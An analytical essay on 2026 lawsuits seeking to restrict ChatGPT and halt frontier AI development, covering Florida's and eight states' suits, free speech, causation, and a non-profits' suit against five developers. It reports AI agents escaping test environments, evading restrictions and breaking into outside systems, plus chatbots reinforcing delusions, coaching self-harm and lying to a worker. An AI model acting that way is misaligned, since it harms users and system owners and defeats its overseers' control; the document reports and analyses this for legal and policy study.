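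The case was in federal court for part of the summer. In September a federal judge returned it to state court because the federal court had no jurisdiction over Florida's consumer-protection claims, according to *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court* (Mealey's, 2026).

On 28 September Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction that went well beyond the June requests. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the injunction would bar minors in Florida from ChatGPT and stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. It would also stop ChatGPT from prolonging conversations to keep users engaged, and target its human-like manner, including its use of the first person. Florida cited incidents in which OpenAI's agents had broken into other organisations' systems. The court does not appear to have ruled on the motion.

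Florida's two main requests differ in how closely they fit its claims. The request to bar minors follows from the claim that ChatGPT injures them. The request to limit new models is for a conditional training pause. A temporary injunction normally protects people from the wrong alleged in the case until the court decides it, and a model that nobody has built is not yet deceiving or injuring anyone in Florida. The state would have to explain how its claims about an existing chatbot justify control over research in California.

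Uthmeier responds that OpenAI wants government control. His office told the court that the defendants had "asked the government to tie them to the mast", and he challenged Altman to join the request "if Sam Altman meant what he said about slowing down" (Walker and Lotz, 2026, *Florida asks court to impose guardrails on ChatGPT*). That is good politics, but a company can support rules for a whole industry and still oppose an order that binds only itself.

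### Eight more states

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. All but Arizona's are Republicans. The eight states allege that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable and seemingly compassionate to win users' trust, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and coached some people to harm themselves or others. The states also allege public nuisance, and Arkansas and Montana accuse the company of collecting children's data unlawfully (Stanciuc, 2026, *'OpenAI is hurting kids'*).

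The states want penalties, damages, the deletion of data and changes to ChatGPT. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the demands would restrict self-improving AI models unless OpenAI can show the models are aligned with human values. As in Florida, these demands go beyond the injuries to ChatGPT users that make up most of the case.

| Plaintiff | Main demands on the product | Kind of stop |
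|---|---|---|
| Two Texas families, December 2024 | Take Character.AI offline until its defects are cured | Withdrawal, with a condition for return |
| The Raine family, August 2025 | Age checks, parental controls, refusals, audits | Restriction |
| Florida, complaint of June 2026 | No misleading safety claims; no data from under-13s without parental consent | Restriction |
| Florida, motion of September 2026 | No minors on ChatGPT; no new models without independent guardrails | Restriction and a conditional training pause |
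| Eight states, October 2026 | Changes to ChatGPT; no self-improving models unless aligned | Restriction and a conditional training pause |

The states' deception claims follow a recent success against Meta. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties on Meta for telling the public its platforms were safe for children when, the state argued, it knew otherwise. A judge later ordered another $567 million in relief. The OpenAI cases may also depend on whether the company told the truth about its product.

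### What the states share with the advocacy groups

As government plaintiffs, Florida and the eight other states can enforce their consumer laws in court without waiting for the FTC and can ask for civil penalties, which CAIDP and EPIC cannot do. Their legal case is still close to CAIDP's. Florida's unfairness test has the same three parts as the federal one. EPIC welcomed Florida's suit in *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*, arguing that "No law has an AI exemption".

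Florida also filled some of the gaps in the evidence from CAIDP, which had trouble showing that OpenAI itself had made a misleading claim. Florida quotes Altman's promotion of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" and describes advertisements that presented ChatGPT as a help with health care, car repairs and running a 2,000-acre farm. The state says the advertisements did not disclose that ChatGPT can make mistakes. This marketing is much better evidence of deception by a seller than a model's lie to a TaskRabbit worker.

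Florida's evidence on how often ChatGPT errs is weaker. The state cites an international study in which about 45% of AI assistants' answers about the news contained errors. The study covered several chatbots and one kind of question, so the figure is not a general error rate for ChatGPT.

In its children's privacy claim, Florida accuses OpenAI of collecting data from children under 13 without proper parental consent. The claim is narrow enough to avoid the weighing problem that CAIDP never solved, but the remedy is also modest, since OpenAI could obtain consent or stop collecting the data.

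### Free speech

Of the available defences, the First Amendment could do the most to stop a court from taking a chatbot offline. If a chatbot's answers are protected speech, an order to shut it down would suppress a vast amount of lawful speech in advance, which US courts almost never allow. OpenAI could also challenge Florida's proposed age bar by citing the Supreme Court's 2011 decision to strike down a California law against selling violent video games to minors.

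The best-known ruling on chatbots came in May 2025 in Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia had sued in Florida after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a Character.AI chatbot and killed himself. The company asked the federal judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case on free-speech grounds. She refused at that early stage, writing that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

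Conway left open the possibility that chatbot output could be protected, and she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive speech. She let the product-liability claims proceed so far as they concerned defects in the app, such as a lack of age checks, rather than the ideas expressed in it. That distinction works well for age checks but less well for the central complaint in these cases, which is about what the chatbots wrote.

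The same dispute continues in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which the gunman killed two people. A widow suing OpenAI argues that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. The gunman's chats with ChatGPT also led Florida to open a criminal investigation. The states can answer a First Amendment defense more easily in part of their case, because the amendment does not protect misleading commercial advertising. A judge could forbid OpenAI to call ChatGPT safe for teenagers without deciding whether ChatGPT's answers are speech.

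### Causation and misuse

OpenAI denied causing Adam Raine's death in its November 2025 answer to the suit. It said that he had suffered from suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had directed him more than 100 times to seek help. His parents could reply that an existing illness does not excuse a company that made it worse, and that the flagged messages gave OpenAI notice of the danger. A jury would still have to judge what Adam would have done without ChatGPT, and it could not determine that from the chat logs.

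In the Florida State University case, OpenAI argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that could have prevented the shooting, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Causation is harder to prove there than in Raine, because the victims never used ChatGPT and another person chose to kill them. Florida's claims that ChatGPT causes addiction and cognitive decline among teenagers are difficult for a different reason, because they need evidence about a population as well as individual chats. Florida's deception claims depend least on causation, because the state can argue that a statement about safety was likely to mislead customers without proving that ChatGPT caused any particular death.

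OpenAI also blamed misuse, pointing out that its terms required parental consent for users under 18 and forbade people to get around its safeguards. Jay Edelson, the Raines' lawyer, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT in the way the company had programmed it to act. The law generally holds companies responsible for misuse they should have foreseen, which favours the family. A company that lets users state their own age should expect children to lie, and it should foresee that a distressed teenager might use a chatbot that is always available.

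### The benefits of a product people already use

Any court asked to order a chatbot's withdrawal would have to consider the people who use it safely, some of whom may depend on it during a crisis. *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (Maples et al., 2024) surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika, and 3% said that it had stopped them from acting on suicidal thoughts. The survey relied on existing users' own reports and had no comparison group, so it cannot establish how many lives Replika saved. But it suggests that switching off a companion chatbot overnight could hurt some of the people the court meant to protect.

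Florida argues that the deaths, addiction and cognitive decline outweigh any benefit of having a chatbot available. It also says OpenAI could have built a safer one by removing the harmful features and following its own scientists' advice on testing. The second argument strengthens the claim that the design is defective, but it weakens any case for withdrawal, because if a safer version is feasible, a court can order the company to provide it and users keep most of the benefits.

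The Consumer Federation of America, an association of US consumer groups, also takes this approach. Its model chatbot bill, a draft law for legislators to adopt, would regulate chatbots rather than ban them.

### Changes without a final judgment

In January 2026 Character Technologies and Google agreed in principle to settle Garcia's case and those of other families, including the Texas plaintiffs. They did not publish the terms. Tech Justice Law Project, a legal group that helped bring the suits, still listed the Garcia and Texas cases as active in February. Settlements spare families a trial but leave the main legal questions open, including whether a judge could have ordered the service offline.

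Character.AI had already restricted its product. In October 2025 it announced that it would bar users under 18 from open-ended chats by 25 November, with a daily limit of two hours in the meantime. Minors could still use other features, such as making videos and stories. The company attributed the change to news reports and regulators' questions about how such chats affect teenagers. It did not credit the lawsuits, though they may well have contributed, since they had generated much of the news coverage. The FTC had also opened its inquiry into companion chatbots the previous month.

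OpenAI announced parental controls within a week or so of the Raine suit and introduced them in September 2025. The timing suggests that the case at least hastened them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Florida attorney general sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over deceptive practices*, the company responded to Florida's suit by pointing to these controls and to a tool that estimates users' ages and gives the more protective version to anyone whose age it cannot confidently estimate.

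GPT-4o is the closest example of a withdrawal, but OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT nineteen days before the Raines sued, when it launched GPT-5 as a replacement on 7 August 2025. Users protested that the new model was colder and that they had lost a companion or creative partner, and OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days.

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models had taken on the qualities people liked. The figure understates demand, because OpenAI had made GPT-5 the default and charged for access to the older model. Even 0.1% could mean hundreds of thousands of users, since more than 800 million people used ChatGPT each week. Many users objected again. Some described the loss as a bereavement, and thousands signed petitions.

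OpenAI did not give the lawsuits as a reason for retiring GPT-4o. By then it faced several more over the model, which gave it an obvious legal motive but does not show that the suits decided the matter. It also had a safety argument, having reported in October 2025 that an updated GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The retirement was incomplete, since OpenAI initially left GPT-4o available to outside developers.

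Some users have gone to court to keep a model as it is. In March 2026 a Vermont man, Seth Brunell, sought an emergency order to stop OpenAI from altering its software, in which he claimed to have identified four different entities. The judge denied his requests the day after he filed them (Vermont Superior Court, *Entry Regarding Motion*, 2026).

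## Existential-risk grounds and the November 2026 lawsuit

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on dangers to humanity as a whole, published its open letter a day before CAIDP's complaint. The institute asked every AI laboratory to pause "the training of AI systems more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused. GPT-4 would have stayed on the market. The institute also urged developers, in a passage that CAIDP quoted, to make "today's powerful, state-of-the-art systems" safer and more accurate, which assumes that people would keep using them.

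More than 1,000 people had signed the letter by the time CAIDP filed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, Elon Musk, and CAIDP's own president, Marc Rotenberg. Rotenberg could back both documents without contradiction, but they would have stopped different activities. OpenAI could have launched new products built on GPT-4 under the letter's terms, while CAIDP's halt to new releases would have allowed it to train a far more powerful model as long as it did not sell it. No leading laboratory paused in response to the letter.

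### What campaigners say about models already in use

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wanted more than a six-month pause. In March 2023 its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in *Time* that governments should shut down the large computer clusters on which companies develop the most powerful models. A literal shutdown could have taken some chatbots offline, because companies also run them on such clusters, but Yudkowsky was writing about training. MIRI's draft international agreement of November 2025 would restrict large training runs and some AI research while explicitly preserving access to current AI applications.

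PauseAI, an international protest group, wants to stop the training of the most powerful general-purpose models until developers can show that the models are safe. It has said on its website that almost all existing AI would remain legal. In *A Narrow Path* (2024), the London campaign group ControlAI proposed a twenty-year ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). It also proposed bans on AI that improves other AI and on AI that can break out of its environment. ControlAI did not present these rules as a demand to withdraw any product, but the ban on AI that can break out might cover some existing models, because AI agents escaped from test environments in 2026.

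None of these documents asks a company to take a particular chatbot off the market. They all predate the 2026 incidents, and the groups may have hardened their views since.

### Why not withdraw existing models?

Someone worried about extinction could argue for withdrawing a model already in use, because a ban on training its successor would leave it running even if it were acting against its developer's wishes. The Universal Guidelines for AI, which CAIDP cited as public policy, require an institution to "terminate the system if human control of the system is no longer possible". CAIDP quoted this rule but did not ask the FTC to have GPT-4 terminated.

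Help with weapons is another possible reason to withdraw a chatbot. If a chatbot could already guide an amateur through making a biological weapon, a training pause would not reduce that danger. The developer might be able to solve the problem by making the model refuse such requests or by limiting sensitive uses to vetted researchers. Withdrawal would become necessary only if users could reliably get around these restrictions.

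Models already in use can also speed up the development of the more powerful ones that campaigners fear. Companies use them to write code and run experiments for their successors, and the revenue pays for more training. A successful release also puts pressure on rivals. CAIDP quoted the GPT-4 system card, in which OpenAI expressed concern that racing between companies could lead to lower safety standards and "accelerated AI timelines".

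Finally, once a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, no court can retrieve the copies. This also limited the reach of Italy's order against DeepSeek. It is a reason to withdraw a dangerous model before its weights spread, and a stronger reason to stop it before release.

The groups focus on training for several reasons. They mostly expect extinction to come from systems more capable than today's, and a ban on building those would take nothing away from current users. Training a leading model also requires many specialised chips in large data centres, which governments can find and inspect more easily than they can police millions of users. And a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it. *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during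 internal cybersecurity tests. A rule that covered only commercial releases would not have prevented that attack.

### The suit against five AI developers

On 12 November 2026 four non-profits asked the Superior Court in San Francisco to stop five developers from building more capable AI. The plaintiffs in Irreplaceable Education Fund et al. v. Anthropic et al. are the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes them as groups focused on tech accountability. The defendants are Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the AI division of Musk's SpaceX. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, leads the plaintiffs' lawyers.

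Public Citizen had until recently campaigned on present harms. Branch (2025), testifying for the group before a House committee, said AI's harms were "no longer speculative" and listed election deepfakes, automated discrimination, workplace surveillance and fraud. Eleven months later the group was suing over possible human extinction, though its publicity led with other dangers. The headline of Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) refers to systems that "proliferate bioweapons and cyberattacks".

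Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* begins with incidents from 2026 in which AI agents left their test environments or got round restrictions and reached outside computer systems, some run by governments. The plaintiffs say companies were investigating thousands of such events. They can therefore point to identifiable organisations whose systems an AI model had entered without permission, which CAIDP could not do in 2023. Most of the known cases did limited damage, though, and Anthropic described the impact of its own cases as minimal in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026).

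### Public nuisance as an unfair business practice

Under the UCL, which the Raines also used, a business practice is unlawful if it breaks some other law, so a plaintiff can borrow a rule from elsewhere and enforce it. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the non-profits name five unlawful practices:

- having AI systems improve themselves repeatedly;
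- developing artificial general intelligence, which would match people at most mental tasks, or superintelligence;
- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

The non-profits also argue that this conduct is a public nuisance. California's Civil Code defines a nuisance to include anything that injures health or obstructs the free use of property, and a nuisance is public if it affects a considerable number of people. According to ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the non-profits say the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems.

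The property argument has better evidence, since the agents did enter other people's systems. But a hack of one company is a private wrong, so the plaintiffs will need to show that the incidents together affect a considerable number of people. The health argument is about what more capable models might do, such as help someone release a pathogen. The UCL allows for future wrongs, because a judge may issue an injunction against anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition. The plaintiffs would still have to persuade the judge that the harm is likely, and US courts have generally been reluctant to forbid a nuisance before it happens.

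California courts have not settled on one test for an "unfair" practice in consumer cases. Some use the FTC's three-part test and others weigh the harm against the practice's usefulness, so the court may have to do the weighing that CAIDP left out. A 1% chance of killing eight billion people would favour the plaintiffs, because it amounts to 80 million expected deaths, which almost no benefit could outweigh. But there is no record of past cases from which to calculate the probability, and experts who have studied the question for years give very different answers. A judge who accepted any figure above zero would also have to consider whether the order would reduce it, since developers elsewhere could carry on.

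### The companies' own warnings

The plaintiffs quote the people who run the companies to show that the danger is real. Sam Altman said in 2015 that "AI will probably most likely lead to the end of the world". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at about 25% in 2025. Musk has spoken of "civilization destruction", and Google DeepMind published a paper on harms that could "permanently destroy humanity". In a filing made that same week for its stock-market launch, Anthropic told investors that the insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

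CAIDP used OpenAI's system card in much the same way. Executives' remarks make it hard for their companies to claim that nobody could have foreseen the danger, but the remarks are poor evidence of how great it is. Altman made his before OpenAI existed. Amodei's "really, really badly" could include outcomes well short of extinction. Companies preparing to sell shares describe every serious risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from investors' lawsuits. One executive's opinion is also weak evidence about another company. The plaintiffs' quotation from Mark Zuckerberg is much milder than the others, acknowledging "safety concerns" and the need to make sure that humanity keeps control.

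The companies can also argue that they gave these warnings to explain why they invest in safety. The plaintiffs, however, contend that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent the harm and do not fully understand how their models work. Hetzscholdt thinks the plaintiffs are too quick to infer a lack of control from incomplete understanding, since society permits aircraft and medicines that nobody can predict perfectly. That comparison is less reassuring because aircraft makers and drug companies must satisfy a regulator before they sell anything, while AI developers in the United States have no equivalent obligation.

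### Standing

Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under the UCL only if they lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. The four non-profits claim that the threat from each company's models forced them to divert resources from other planned work. They do not say that an AI agent attacked them.

California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in California Medical Association v. Aetna (2023). The association's staff had spent working hours helping doctors respond to an insurer's policy, and the court held that this time could count as lost money. Spending on the lawsuit itself does not count. The companies will probably argue that groups devoted to tech accountability were doing their ordinary work when they turned to AI. The plaintiffs will need records of specific projects they cut or postponed.

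The argument would be riskier in federal court. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar claim by doctors' groups opposed to an abortion drug, holding that an organisation cannot create standing by spending money to oppose a defendant's actions. That ruling gave the non-profits a good reason to sue in state court under state law.

### The order the plaintiffs want

News reports differ on what the requested order would prohibit. Claims Journal reports that it would bar further development of products like ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ABC News refers to developing or deploying new models. EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026) gives the most exact version, and Hetzscholdt's account agrees with it. In that version, the order would bar the companies from developing or deploying AI systems more capable than their most capable ones on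 12 November 2026, and from letting AI systems autonomously conduct or direct research towards more capable AI.

This would pause training, halt new releases and limit how the companies use AI in their own laboratories. It would not withdraw existing chatbots, and companies could apparently still release new models that were no more capable than the old ones. The non-profits are not asking for damages.

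Three of the five practices the plaintiffs call unlawful concern systems already deployed, yet the order would leave those systems running. CAIDP's complaint had the same gap between its allegations and its remedy. The plaintiffs can reply that the damage done by today's models has been tolerable, but that the damage done by their successors may not be. That is a sensible reason for the order, but it makes the hacking incidents mainly evidence about models that do not exist yet.

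The order would also be hard to enforce. If a new model were better at mathematics than the old one but worse at hacking, the court would need a way to decide whether it was "more capable" overall. A company with a powerful unreleased model could argue that this model sets the limit, and then start selling it. To apply the ban on AI-run research, a judge would have to decide how much human direction makes research no longer autonomous.

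In September, before the lawsuit was filed, Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported that attorneys were cautious about suing over extinction before a disaster. California judges can also decline to decide a UCL claim that would draw them into complex economic policy. The companies could invoke that rule by pointing to the November elections, in which Democrats won control of Congress after calling for AI regulation. They could also cite the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary safety commitments that several AI companies signed in September. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026), the signatories have until 31 December to hire outside auditors. The plaintiffs would presumably answer that a voluntary accord is no substitute for a court order.

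Meta declined to comment on the suit, and the other companies did not immediately respond. No defendant had filed an answer by 13 November, according to Bot Mutiny, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

OpenAI may repeat what it said in response to Florida's motion for limits on new models. A spokesman said then that the company had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards, and that rules should cover "the entire AI industry – not just one company". The non-profits have partly addressed the second point by suing five developers at once. OpenAI later reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its pause had ended on 1 October. The plaintiffs could use this to argue that a company can end a voluntary pause whenever it likes.

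Bot Mutiny notes a separate lawsuit with the opposite complaint, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division illegally agreed to slow AI development. If that claim has merit, a court order might be a safer way for rivals to stop together than a private agreement.

### How the two grounds differ

| | Present harm | Existential risk |
|---|---|---|
| Who is injured | Particular people, such as a child or a user whose data leaked | Potentially everyone, including people who never use AI |
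| What the plaintiff must prove | What the product did, and that it caused or is likely to cause the injury | That future systems are likely enough to escape control or cause a catastrophe |
| What would end the stop | Specific changes, such as age checks or a privacy notice | Convincing evidence that developers can control more capable systems |
| Whether a safer product is enough | Usually | Only if the safety methods also work on more capable models |

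OpenAI satisfied Italy's privacy regulator in about four weeks because the regulator had given it a list of required changes. Nobody could write a comparable list for superintelligence today. Researchers can test whether a model refuses to help with a weapon, but they have no agreed test of whether people could control a system much more capable than themselves. The harm from a failed experiment might also be irreversible. A halt on existential grounds could therefore last for years. A court can lift an injunction when circumstances change, but the companies would have to show they had solved a problem on which they have made limited progress.

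Sometimes an improvement on one ground makes matters worse on the other. A chatbot that makes fewer mistakes about tax law is better for consumers, but if it does so because it reasons better, it may also be closer to the systems MIRI wants to prevent. Barring teenagers from ChatGPT, by contrast, could protect them without affecting the risk of extinction. The two grounds overlap most when an AI agent breaks into someone's computer, because the owner has suffered an actual injury and the developer has failed to control its model.

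### Do extinction warnings distract from present harms?

Some researchers who study AI's present harms objected to the Future of Life Institute's letter. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written the "Stochastic Parrots" paper on the dangers of large language models, responded within days that talk of an imagined apocalypse drew attention away from exploited workers, biased systems and the concentration of power in a few companies. CAIDP, which relied on both the letter and their paper, presented the call for a moratorium as following from Gebru's earlier work. It also quoted Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group, who warned that hype about AI's abilities can "distract from pressing concerns" such as dependence on a handful of firms.

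The objection has some merit. Legislators have limited time, and a company may prefer a debate about hypothetical superintelligence to one about how it treats customers now. The company can also benefit from suggestions that its product is powerful enough to end the world.

Evidence on public opinion suggests otherwise. In *Existential Risk Narratives About AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi described three survey experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Headlines about AI catastrophe made readers more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about bias or misinformation, and the immediate harms remained the greater concern. The experiments measured opinions shortly after people read the headlines, so they do not show how legislators divide their time or foundations divide their money.

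Another reply is that both camps need much the same oversight, and Rotenberg's signature on the letter is consistent with that view. CAIDP wanted outside assessment and public reporting of incidents, and the institute's letter called for "new and capable regulatory authorities dedicated to AI". An inspector with access to a company's models could check whether they are biased and whether they provide help with biological weapons. A public register of incidents could record both leaked chats and escaped AI agents.

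The agreement does not extend to openness. CAIDP criticised OpenAI for hiding how it built GPT-4, and quoted the researchers Abeba Birhane and Deborah Raji on the value of letting diverse users probe a model for faults. People worried about extinction have reason to want some of that information kept from rival developers, and to oppose the release of model weights, which nobody can recall once they are public. A regulator could satisfy both camps by inspecting the details in confidence, but independent researchers would then have to trust its judgment. The camps also have different priorities, so an agency with money for only one team of inspectors would have to choose between testing chatbots that children use today and testing unreleased models.
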